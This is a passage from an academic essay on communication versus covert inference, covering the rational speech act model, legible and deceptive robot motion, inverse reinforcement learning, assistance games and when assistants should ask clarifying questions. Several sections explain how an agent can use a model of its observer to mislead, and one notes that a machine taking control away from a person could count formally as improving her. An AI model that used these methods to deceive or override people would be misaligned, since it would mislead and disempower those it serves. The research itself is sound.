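Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned this kind of inference into a calculation, which researchers now call the rational speech act model. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, give its general form. A literal listener takes words at face value, a speaker picks words that would inform such a listener, and a pragmatic listener works back from her words to what she must have had in mind. With *w* for the state of the world and *u* for the utterance, the three are:

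Literal listener: P_Lit(*w* | *u*) ∝ ⟦*u*⟧(*w*) · P(*w*)

Speaker: P_S(*u* | *w*) ∝ exp(α · log P_Lit(*w* | *u*))

Pragmatic listener: P_L(*w* | *u*) ∝ P_S(*u* | *w*) · P(*w*)

Here ⟦*u*⟧(*w*) is 1 if the utterance *u* is true in state *w* and 0 if it is false, P(*w*) is the probability of the state before anyone speaks, and α measures how strongly the speaker prefers more informative utterances. The sign ∝ means that the values on the right-hand side are scaled to add up to 1 across all options.

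Goodman and Frank illustrate the model with a plain face, a face with glasses, and a face with glasses and a hat. The speaker knows which one is her friend, and she can say only "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat". She says "my friend has glasses". Suppose each face was equally likely to be the friend before she spoke, and α is 1.

| Friend's face | Literal listener after "glasses" | Chance that the speaker would say "glasses" | Pragmatic listener after "glasses" |
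|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Glasses only | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Glasses and hat | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

On hearing "glasses", the literal listener can rule out only the plain face. A speaker whose friend has only glasses has to say "glasses", because "hat" would be false. If her friend has both, "hat" would make the literal listener certain, while "glasses" would make him give the right face a probability of 1/2. She chooses between the words in proportion to these probabilities, so she says "hat" two times in three. The pragmatic listener therefore knows that "glasses" has a probability of 1 if the friend has only glasses and 1/3 if the friend has both. He gives 3/4 to the face with only glasses, because the speaker would probably have said "hat" if her friend had both. If α is 2, a speaker whose friend has both says "glasses" only one time in five, and the pragmatic listener's 3/4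 rises to 5/6.

Frank and Goodman tested the model with coloured shapes instead of faces. Some participants bet on which word a speaker would use for an object, and others bet on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". A third group bet on the object after learning only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, which measured how likely each object was to be mentioned at all. The model's predictions correlated with the speakers' bets at 0.98 and with the listeners' at 0.99. The listener correlation was 0.87 without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100. The fit is impressive, but the games were very simple and gave nobody a reason to suspect the speaker.

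### What the model gives an eavesdropper and a liar

The pragmatic listener's equation has no term for whom the speaker is addressing. A stranger at the next table who can see the same three faces and knows the two available words will also arrive at 3/4. The speaker did not mean to inform him and may not know he is there, so he has learned what she thinks by covert inference, using the same calculation her friend across the table used to understand her. His one disadvantage is that he may lack their common ground. If he doesn't know that she could have said "hat", he can't infer anything from her not saying it, and he stays at 1/2.

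A speaker can also use the speaker's equation to deceive. Suppose the friend has both glasses and a hat, but the speaker wants the listener to pick the face with only glasses. She puts that face into the equation in place of the true one, and the result is to say "glasses". This is true of the friend, yet it raises the listener's probability for the wrong face from 1/3 to 3/4. A literal listener's probability would rise only to 1/2, so the better a listener is at taking hints, the more the word misleads him.

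The listener can defend himself by allowing for a less helpful speaker in his calculation. Let *d* be the probability that a speaker whose friend has both would say "glasses" to mislead him, and suppose that she otherwise chooses as before. His probability for the face with glasses only is then 3/(4 + 2*d*). It falls to 3/5 if *d* is one half, and to 1/2 if he is sure of the trick, which is the probability he would get from the literal meaning of the word alone. This defence requires a richer model of the speaker than honest conversation does. Goodman and Frank report that participants mostly did no better than chance in games that took more levels of reasoning about each other than the three faces, although a more recent study found signs of deeper reasoning in about 15% of people.

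### Motion that reveals a goal or hides it

The same problem arises without words when robots work near people. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable motion, which an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer work out the goal quickly. The two can conflict. A robot reaching for the left of two bottles may have to swing further left than the reach requires, so that nobody thinks it is reaching for the bottle on the right.

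In their model the observer assumes that the robot moves efficiently. After it has gone from its start *S* to a point *Q*, he judges each possible goal *G* by

P(*G* | path so far) ∝ exp(−*C* − *V*_G(*Q*) + *V*_G(*S*)) · P(*G*)

where *C* is the cost of the path so far and *V*_G is the cost of the cheapest path to *G* from the point in brackets. A goal is likely if the robot has not wasted much effort on the way to it. The legibility of a whole path that takes time *T* is then a weighted average of the probability of the true goal:

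Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to *t*) · (*T* − *t*) d*t* / ∫ (*T* − *t*) d*t*

The weight *T* − *t* is largest at the beginning, so a path scores well if it makes the goal clear early.

Suppose two goals, A and B, are each 10 metres from the start and 4.7 metres from each other, cost is distance in metres, and the robot is going to A. After the robot has travelled 5 metres, the observer's belief about its goal depends on where it is.

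| First 5 metres | Distance left to A | Distance left to B | Observer's probability for A | Total path to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards A | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.73 | 10.0 |
| Wide, on A's side | 5.5 | 7.4 | 0.87 | 10.5 |
| Up the middle | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.50 | 10.3 |
| Wide, on B's side | 7.4 | 5.5 | 0.13 | 12.4 |

The legible robot takes the wide path on A's side, while a robot designed to mislead would take the path on B's side. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa kept the model of the observer but changed how the robot uses it in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014) and a longer version, *Deceptive robot motion* (2015). Their deceptive robot picks the path that minimises ∫ P(true goal | path up to *t*) d*t*. With two goals, this is the same as making the wrong goal look as likely as possible.

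People also find this strategy without the mathematics. When the researchers asked six novices to draw deceptive paths, 67% of the paths exaggerated the movement towards a wrong goal, while about 5% were meant to keep the goal ambiguous. The robot's computed paths deceived people almost as well as a professional animator's path did. But the strategy that worked best in a single encounter stopped working when the robot had to deceive repeatedly. A robot that can calculate how misleading a path would be can also avoid misleading people by accident.

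A single planner can make an agent's goal clear to some observers while hiding it from others, as in the 2019 method for an agent watched by friends and adversaries. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) give each observer a number between −1 and 1. The planner tries to make the robot's goal clear to observers with positive numbers and to mislead or avoid those with negative ones, taking into account which part of the path each can see. Once a robot has been built to make its goal clear, it takes little further work to build one that deceives.

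Revealing a goal and misleading an observer about it rely on the same model of the observer, but they are not equally easy. In the example with two goals, swinging wide to reveal the goal adds half a metre to the robot's path, while swinging wide to mislead adds 2.4 metres because the robot has to come back. The extra distance is hardly a safeguard against deception, since the robot can hide its goal until late by going up the middle, which adds only 0.3 metres.

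Legible motion is also an imperfect analogue of speech. The observer in the model interprets the robot's motion as if the robot were unaware of him. He need not realise that it is trying to inform him, so the path works more like Grice's photograph than like the drawing. The parallel shows how easily an agent can use a model of its observer to deceive, but not that everything people do when they talk can be reduced to using such a model.

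### Communicating with less mind-reading

Some philosophers deny that ordinary conversation requires much mind-reading. Ruth Millikan explains language by the functions its expressions serve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* presents this approach as one of two alternatives to Grice. Speakers keep saying "it's raining" and hearers keep believing them because this has benefited both often enough. A hearer can rely on that history and come to believe that it is raining without thinking about the speaker's mind, much as if he had looked out of the window. Sperber and Wilson reply that however much meaning is encoded, the hearer still has to use the context to decide, for instance, whom "they" refers to.

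Richard Moore keeps Grice's account but argues in *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development* that acting on Grice's intentions need not involve elaborate thoughts about thoughts. A child who catches her father's eye and then points has done two simple things, addressing him and showing him something. *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory?* (Rakoczy and Behne, 2019) describes a puzzle that such an account would help with. Young children hold conversations, yet do not seem capable of the higher-order mind-reading that Grice's followers say conversation needs.

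*Communication without Metapsychology*, published by Cognition and Culture, challenges Scott-Phillips more directly. It accepts that listeners must make inferences but denies that these must be about mental states. A person solving a crossword infers the answers from spelling, general knowledge and the conventions of clues, without knowing anything about the setter's psychology. A chess player can use the rules to anticipate an opponent who plays sensibly. The essay also reworks the case of Mary and the berries. If two people are picking berries together and one catches the other's eye and slowly eats some, the other can conclude that the berries are edible just by asking what such a display is for in a shared task.

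The essay's argument from effort is less convincing. It notes that people understand strangers as easily as friends, although they know far more about their friends' minds, and that scientific inference is slow while conversation is fast. But Sperber and Wilson already describe comprehension as fast and unconscious, so the argument works only against a version of the theory that treats comprehension as deliberate reasoning. The essay allows that mind-reading matters when signals are improvised or an opponent starts making irrational moves. In many mixed-motive encounters, though, the rules are not enough to predict even ordinary moves. The rules of chess exclude illegal moves but leave dozens of legal ones, and negotiators want to know which permitted move the other side will make.

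### What a speaker takes on

Bart Geurts proposed in 2019 that communication is primarily a matter of sharing commitments, a view that Harris (2019) sets out and criticises in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*. For Geurts, a commitment is a relation between people in which *a* is committed to *b* to act consistently with the truth of *p*. This entitles *b* to act on *p*, and to hold *a* responsible for the consequences if *p* turns out false. A person can have such a commitment without suspecting it. Assertions and promises both create commitments, but a promise also makes *p* the speaker's goal.

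Harris objects that commitments nobody knows about would not affect behaviour. Suppose that *a* commits to *p*, but both parties mistakenly believe that *a* committed to the opposite. On Geurts's account the original commitment might survive, yet both would act on the mistaken one. A commitment thus guides behaviour only through what people believe about it, and they have to read each other well enough to agree on what it is. This seems right, and it is a reason to doubt that commitments can fully replace intentions.

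An utterance can both express an intention and make a commitment, though. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, Barney tells Betty "I'll feed the cat", and it becomes common ground that he has expressed an intention to feed the cat and has undertaken to do so. A neighbour who overhears him through the wall can infer the intention as well as Betty can. But if the cat goes hungry, Barney has let down Betty, not the neighbour. The objection that communication is mind-reading therefore does not refute the argument from accountability, because that argument never depended on listeners using a special kind of inference.

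Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki add that declaring a plan can change how predictable a person is. They argue that people understand one another partly because they make themselves understandable. People learn what others expect of someone with a given belief or desire, accept criticism when they fall short, and adjust their behavior to match. Zawidzki calls this mindshaping. A colleague who announces that she will finish a draft by Friday gives others evidence that she will, and also gives herself a reason to do it. An observer who secretly infers that she will probably finish by then gives her no such reason. Grice's remark that a previously declared plan counts heavily, though not conclusively, as evidence of an intention is consistent with the announcement being both evidence and a reason.

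Mindshaping depends on people caring about living up to what they have said. A confidence trickster declares plans so that he can exploit the expectation that people keep to their plans. This expectation is useful to him because most people do keep to them.

### How much a shared ability proves

The objection succeeds against a simple version of the case for open communication, in which talk and covert inference draw on different skills. Listeners use a model of the speaker to work out what the words leave unsaid, and an eavesdropper can use the same model just as well. But this doesn't show that every improvement in communication improves covert inference equally, because the two abilities can also depend on other things that develop separately.

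A richer shared language can replace some mind-reading. If the speaker with the three faces can also say "glasses, but no hat", the literal listener, who has no model of the speaker, becomes certain of the right face. With the smaller vocabulary, even the pragmatic listener gave it a probability of only 3/4. Goodman and Frank note that helpful speakers often do say such things, perhaps because they aren't sure that the listener will draw the inference. A shared language doesn't help someone watching a person who says nothing, but it does help an eavesdropper who knows it, so the speaker and listener may have to keep the channel private.

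Children's development also suggests that these abilities develop at different times. Harris cites evidence that children manage direct requests and statements before indirect ones, begin to deceive and to detect deception later still, and master irony last. He takes this order as support for Grice's view, since it matches the gradual growth of mind-reading. But the same order also means that children can do a lot of useful communicating before they have much skill at deception.

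Language models can be better at inferring what a speaker means than at deciding when to ask her. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi et al., 2026) tested three models from 2025 on building block structures from instructions that sometimes omitted a colour or a number. One speaker, Pia, omitted only what the context made clear. Another, Lisa, sometimes omitted details that the context would lead a builder to get wrong. The models filled Pia's gaps as she intended in 89% to 98% of cases, and their confidence ratings showed that they had noticed Lisa was less reliable. Yet when they could ask a question for a small penalty, they did not use this knowledge well. Some asked too many questions regardless of who was speaking, and others guessed when they should have asked. In this task, the models' skill at overt communication lagged behind their inference, so improving inference alone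 would probably not have helped much.

None of this measures how fast the abilities grow relative to each other. Measuring that would require experiments that train them separately. Until such experiments are done, the objection is strongest against research that teaches agents to give and understand hints, and weakest against research on explicit messages that leave the listener little to infer.

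## The view that agents should infer first and ask when it pays

Many researchers who build robots and digital assistants treat what a person says and what she does as two sources of evidence about what she wants. They have no general preference between the two, and think a machine should use whichever is worth the time and effort. Watching someone who is acting anyway usually takes little extra effort, while a question takes up her time. So the machine should infer what it can, and ask only when the answer is likely to improve its decision enough to justify the trouble of asking. On this view, it hardly matters whether understanding speech and interpreting behavior draw on one ability or two.

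### Reasons not to ask

Sometimes an agent can only infer because nobody can answer, as when searchers cannot reach a missing hiker. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave language models maps from 65 real searches for missing hikers and had them predict where each hiker would be found. GPT-5.5 classified 36 of the hikers as having ended up near a landmark, such as a trail junction or a stream crossing. In those cases, adding a prompt about such landmarks cut the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. A rescue team couldn't count on this gain, because GPT-5.5 was given the true locations when it sorted the cases, and over all 65 the average error fell by only 11 metres. In other situations, agents could communicate but don't have time, as when a car approaches a pedestrian who is looking at a phone.

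The other person may also be unable to say what she wants. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) describes a traveller who wants an itinerary for a city she doesn't know, and so can't tell the assistant what type of visitor she is. Other people have no settled preference. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) draws on the psychologist Paul Slovic's view that people construct their preferences while being asked about them. Someone who wants cake ingredients may decide only during the conversation that she wants a dairy-free vanilla cake for twelve.

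Questions are also a burden. Park and colleagues point out that people often leave details out of a request because the details aren't worth their time. An assistant that asks about every missing detail makes them do the work they were trying to avoid.

Finally, what people say may be false. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recall King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Midas was sincere, but people whose interests conflict with the listener's may lie. A listener can check for both mistakes and lies by looking at what people do. If a customer says that price doesn't matter but always buys the cheapest model, a shop has reason to doubt the statement.

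### Trusting choices over words

Economists have long trusted people's choices more than their statements, because buyers have to spend money on what they choose but can say whatever they like in a survey. In Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, a shopper who could afford either of two baskets of goods and buys the first reveals that she prefers it.

The theory assumes that she chooses consistently. Suppose she buys 2 apples and 4 loaves in a week when an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each basket cost her 10, and each time the other basket would have cost 8. She has therefore revealed that she prefers each basket to the other. Her tastes may have changed, or she may not have been choosing the basket she liked best, but the purchases don't show which.

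*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) accepts revealed preference as an often reasonable approximation, but notes that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail. Behavioural economists have also found evidence that people depart from rational choice in systematic ways. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Observers can also influence the choices they then treat as evidence. A system that shows people manipulative adverts may conclude from the resulting purchases that they like the products.

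So choices, like statements, are only indirect evidence of what someone wants. To interpret either, an observer needs some account of how wants lead to choices or words.

### Working backwards from actions

Inverse planning supplies such an account for actions. The observer assumes that people plan more or less sensibly, and asks which combination of goals and beliefs would have made the observed action likely:

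P(goal, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | goal, beliefs) · P(goal, beliefs)

How much an observer learns about someone's goal from her action depends on what he assumes about her beliefs. Suppose a woman opens the left-hand kitchen cupboard, and her housemate wonders whether she wants tea or coffee, which he thinks equally likely. Tea is kept on the left. Coffee was there too until yesterday, when he moved it to the right. Nine times in ten, people open the cupboard they think they need. If he is sure that she knows about the move, his probability for tea rises to 0.9. If he is sure that she doesn't know, it stays at 0.5, because she would be equally likely to open the left cupboard for either drink. If he thinks there is an even chance that she knows, the probability of her opening the left cupboard for coffee is 0.5, and his probability for tea becomes 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64.

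Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea from single goals to a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation or course of action according to how much the person values it. Given observations of her behaviour, an algorithm searches for reward functions that would make it at least roughly optimal. Usually many fit. For instance, if the reward is zero everywhere, any behaviour is optimal.

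The standard version models covert inference because the person acts as if no learner existed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with using it to build a helpful robot. One, which is easy to fix, is that a robot watching someone make coffee could come to want coffee itself instead of learning that she wants it. The other is that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot how to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare supplies are, and let it ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

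### When the person knows that the robot is learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead propose an assistance game. A human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but at first only the human knows what it is. The human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, so neither needs a separate instruction to do so.

In their example, a woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot doesn't know. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

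| She makes | Value of her items | Robot then makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, and the robot would conclude that it should make only staples. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. So the best way to teach is not always to act as an expert would alone, even when the robot expects an expert.

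Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. One simulated teacher headed straight for the best spot and stayed there. Another chose a route that would help the robot learn, such as one that visited both good areas of the map. The robot estimated the reward more accurately and performed better after learning from the second teacher. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve such games that doesn't require assuming the human is rational. In their solutions, the human teaches and the robot interprets her behaviour as teaching, which is close to what Grice meant by communication.

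The assistance game thus allows both overt communication and covert inference. But the two players share a single reward by definition, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. This makes the game a good model of a person and her own assistant but a poor model of two companies negotiating.

### Words and deeds in one equation

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) goes further and treats everything a person says or does as a choice from a set of options. The robot needs to know what else the person could have done, and what each option would mean for its own behaviour.

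| What she does | What she could have done | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two paths shown to her | Picked the other | The two paths |
| Demonstrates a path | Demonstrated any other | That path and all others |
| Says "Do not go over the water" | Given another instruction | Paths that fit each instruction |
| Switches the robot off | Let it carry on | Stopping here and finishing the planned path |
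| Leaves her shoes lined up by the door | Left them in some other state | The past actions that would have led to each state |

If *r* is her reward function, *C* the set of options, and ψ(*c*) the robot behaviour that corresponds to option *c*, then the probability that she chooses *c* is

P(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(β · *r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β · *r*(ψ(*c*′)))

where the sum runs over all options *c*′ in *C*, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work back from her choice to *r*.

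Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug and thinks she is equally likely to mind or not. Crossing is worth −2 to her if she minds and 1 if she doesn't, while stopping is worth 0 either way. With β set to 1, she would switch the robot off with probability 0.88 if she minds and 0.27 if she doesn't. If she switches it off, the robot's probability that she minds rises from 0.5 to 0.77. It would rise by the same amount if she instead had the choice of saying "stop" or "carry on" and said "stop".

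Jeon and colleagues distinguish information that people communicate on purpose from information that they leak, but put both into the same equation, which makes them easy to combine. The equation works only if the robot considers the right options, and they warn that it can go wrong when nobody has specified those options. If she switched the robot off because it was too noisy, the robot has learned something false about rugs. Saying "stop, you're too loud" would have prevented the mistake.

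### The same conduct, opposite wishes

Armstrong and Mindermann show that observing a person, however long, cannot replace assumptions about how rational she is. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which is everything that turns her wants into behaviour, including her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). It follows from these definitions that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

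In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand that loses only to one unlikely pair of cards, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. It may be that she wants Bob's money and has judged from her cards that she will probably win. Or it may be that she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and has judged from his confidence that he will probably win. Her call could therefore come from a wish to win or a wish to lose.

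An observer could try to settle the matter by watching Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards, but this works only if the observer assumes that she then acts sensibly on what she wants. Without this assumption, three other explanations fit everything she will ever do. She may want nothing and act from habit. She may want to do whatever she does at each moment, for its own sake. Or she may want the opposite of what she seems to want and always choose the worst action for getting it.

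Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out these explanations, however far-fetched they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to that length. The explanations that appeal to habit or to doing things for their own sake are close to the shortest possible, because they need little beyond a record of the behaviour. A realistic account of Alice would probably be longer, because it would have to specify how strong each of her biases is, though Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this.

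People still understand one another well enough to agree on a great deal. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. The result is therefore compatible with inference that starts from sensible assumptions, but it undermines the idea that conduct is hard evidence while talk is only opinion.

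Asking Alice what she wants doesn't strictly escape the problem. Her answer is also behaviour, and an observer who assumes nothing can't rule out that she always says the opposite of what she wants. The observer also can't simply defer to her view of herself. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

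But asking changes which assumptions the observer needs. To interpret the call, he needs to know how Alice weighs cards against behaviour, how well she plays, and how she feels about Bob. To interpret "I'm in it for the money", he needs to assume that she knows her own mind, uses words in the usual way and has no reason to mislead him. Among friends these assumptions are often safer than the first set, but at a poker table the assumption that she has no reason to mislead him is not.

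### What a question is worth

If both routes give fallible evidence, an assistant needs a way to decide when to ask. Suppose it has to choose between options A and B. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants A, and the right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If it guesses, it chooses A and expects 7. If it asks and always gets a correct answer, it expects 10 minus the burden of asking, measured on the same scale. So it should ask if that burden is less than 3.

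If the answer is right only 90% of the time, following it is worth 9, and the assistant should ask only if asking subtracts less than 2 from that. If answers are right 70% of the time or less, the question has no value, because A would be at least as likely as B even after the answer "B", and the assistant would have no reason to change its decision.

The value of asking also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the wrong choice deletes the user's files and is worth −90, guessing has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 90, or −20, and a perfect answer is worth up to 30. If mistakes are easy to correct, asking may be pointless. Suppose the assistant tries A and fixes the mistake if the user objects. The expected value is then 10 minus 0.3 times the value lost in a correction. If asking reduces the value by 1, asking first is better only when a correction would reduce it by more than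 about 3.3.

Now suppose that the assistant can first look at the user's past choices, which point to the right option 85% of the time, and that looking does not reduce the payoff. The choices point to A in 64% of cases, and the assistant is then 93% sure of A, so a perfect answer would add only 0.7 to the expected payoff. They point to B in the other 36%, and the assistant is then only 71% sure of B, so a perfect answer would add 2.9. If asking a question reduces the payoff by 2, the assistant should act at once when the choices point to A and ask when they point to B.

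| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess | 7.00 |
| Always ask | 8.00 |
| Look and never ask | 8.50 |
| Look, then ask only if the record points to B | 8.83 |

This is the argument for inferring first in its simplest form. Inference both improves the guess and shows which cases deserve a question.

### Assistants that calculate before they ask

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) turned this calculation into REVOIR, a method for language models. The model lists several things the user might mean and weighs each by how well it fits the conversation. It then drafts possible questions, simulates the user's answers, and estimates how well it could act after hearing them. It asks only if that value, minus a penalty for the question and answer, exceeds the value of acting now.

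They first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, where its answers were more accurate than those of models that simply reasoned step by step. Methods that asked whatever would most reduce uncertainty came close in accuracy but, with GPT-5.4-mini, needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Some of what they learned presumably didn't affect the answer. When users could also correct a wrong answer, a small Llama model needed fewer questions and corrections in total with REVOIR than with any other method.

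The second test involved cooking for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. After seeing examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that earlier researchers had trained specifically for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than a policy of always asking. However, language models played the users in both tests, and real people may answer less helpfully. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with the next one.

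A question that isn't worth asking on average may still matter a lot to a few people. In the model that Park and colleagues use, each user has *n* yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but departs from the group's taste on each item with probability *p*. The assistant asks about *k* items and guesses the rest. If *B* of its guesses are wrong, the user's benefit is *n* − *k* − *B*.

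With ten items and *p* = 0.1, guessing without asking gets half the items right if the groups are equally large, for a benefit of 5. One question usually reveals the user's group and raises the average benefit to 7.38. If 90% of users belong to one group, the assistant does better to ask nothing and assume that everyone shares the majority's taste. The average is then 8.2, and asking a question would lower it to 7.38. But silent inference does well here largely by ignoring the minority's taste, so members of the majority get 9 and members of the minority get 1.

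Park and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, subtracting the value of 0.3 correct guesses for each question asked. Asking four questions gave the highest average benefit, but with a strong enough preference for equality, it was best to ask all ten. In their theoretical model, extreme concern for the worst-off can eventually reduce the best number of questions again.

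*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to longer conversations. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters.) A simulated user begins with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy", and the assistant must work out which of 15 specific tasks the user means. The assistant's score is 1.5 times a measure of how highly it ranks the true task, minus 0.02 for each turn. Moving the true task up one place therefore offsets the penalty for about five turns, which gives the assistant a strong incentive to keep asking. Yet the models ranked the true task first only 22% to 32% of the time on average, depending on the type of task, partly because many stopped asking too soon. Training a small model on this kind of score improved its results.

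These calculations all depend on considering the right possibilities. Ma and colleagues have a language model propose goals during a conversation, discard those that no longer fit, and compare the rest in pairs. In an isolated test on multiple-choice questions, pairwise comparison always found the right answer when it was among the candidates, while simpler prompts found it about 55% to 65% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, every method was right about a third of the time. An assistant cannot calculate the value of asking about a possibility it hasn't generated, though a user who is free to talk may bring it up anyway.

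### Coordinating without a word

Two people can sometimes coordinate without communicating, by each inferring what the other will choose. Suppose two people who cannot talk must each name a number from 1 to 100, and win a prize only if they match. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 100 win, and the prize is the same for each. Yet people often settle on 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. They stand out, and each player expects them to stand out to the other.

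Aharon and colleagues compared more than 20 language models with people who had answered 28 multiple-choice questions of this kind in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so that random choice scores about 1. When told just to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more than people did, though this may reflect shared habits of choice rather than any thought about a partner. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they favoured options in the middle and missed cultural cues.

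More reasoning didn't help. One model wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then chose the first option on a shuffled list. But telling the models to choose what was most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to human level or above. They seem to have had the necessary knowledge but failed to identify it as relevant.

In a game with partly conflicting interests, two players divided up disks on a board without talking. If they agreed on who should get a disk, that player received its value, and if they disagreed, both lost a fifth of that value. Aharon and colleagues tested two models, and the larger one played much like a strategy that gives each disk to the nearest player. Both sides did well. So players can coordinate silently despite some conflict of interest when there is an obvious way to share. Like conversation, this depends on shared background, but silent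 players cannot check whether they share it. If they can communicate, saying "let's both say 50" is easier and safer.

### The cost of being read

The calculation with options A and B included no downside to consulting the user's past choices. There was none for the assistant, but the user may not want anyone to go through them. She might be embarrassed by what they show, worry about who else will learn it, or object to someone working out her wishes without telling her.

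One response is to add a penalty, *v*, for inferring what she has not chosen to reveal. Looking first and asking when necessary is then worth 8.83 − *v*, against 8 for asking straight away. If *v* is more than 0.83, the assistant should ask without looking at the record. Open communication can therefore be the better choice under this framework without any change to its logic.

In principle an assistance game already includes such a cost, since the robot shares the human's reward, which reflects her dislike of being watched. In practice researchers have to add it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include costs for reading questions, writing answers and receiving unwanted actions, but not for the assistant's silent guesses about the user. Park and colleagues give privacy as one reason their assistant asks about individual preferences and not about the user's group, since a traveller may not want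 to reveal her exact finances. But the assistant then uses her answers to infer whether she belongs with the budget travellers or the luxury ones, which doesn't respect her reluctance.

A cost term also allows a large enough benefit to outweigh any objection. Someone who thinks that others need her permission to infer things about her would want a rule that forbids some inferences, however useful they are. Armstrong and Mindermann face a related difficulty in defining what it means to override a person's wishes. By their definition, a machine that took control away from an irrational person could count as improving her, and they acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

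An observer whose interests conflict with the target's has no reason to include *v* unless a law or a contract makes him bear it. Even a well-meaning observer has to find out how large *v* is. He could infer it from how carefully she guards her privacy, but she might object to that inference too. If he asked her instead, she would learn that he was considering making inferences about her.

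## The view that incentives matter more than the route

Economists see an ordinary incentive problem both in an observer who invades someone's privacy without bearing the harm and in a speaker who profits from lying, and they would address it by changing what each gains. Those who design rules and contracts therefore tend to ask whether the information is true, whether anyone can check it, and whether the person it concerns gave it up on terms she accepts. They care less whether it came from speech or observation, since people can mislead by either route.

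Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, apply similar thinking to AI agents. They list private information among the factors that can lead agents to miscoordinate, deceive one another or fight. They want researchers to study remedies including information design, which means choosing who learns what in order to influence how people act.

### How much a biased speaker can convey

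In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an expert will reveal to a decision-maker who wants something slightly different. Suppose a consultant knows how much money a project needs, θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Her client doesn't know θ but sets the budget, *a*. He wants the budget to match the need, so his loss is (*a* − θ)². She wants it higher by *b*, her bias, so her loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)². What she tells him affects their losses only through the budget he sets, and both of them know *b*.

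Suppose *b* is 0.1. If he believed any figure she gave, she would name one that was 0.1 too high. If he subtracted 0.1, she would add 0.2. He therefore can't trust an exact figure, but he can trust a coarse statement, because it doesn't let her exaggerate slightly. If she can say only "low" or "high", a false "high" may bring a much larger budget than she wants.

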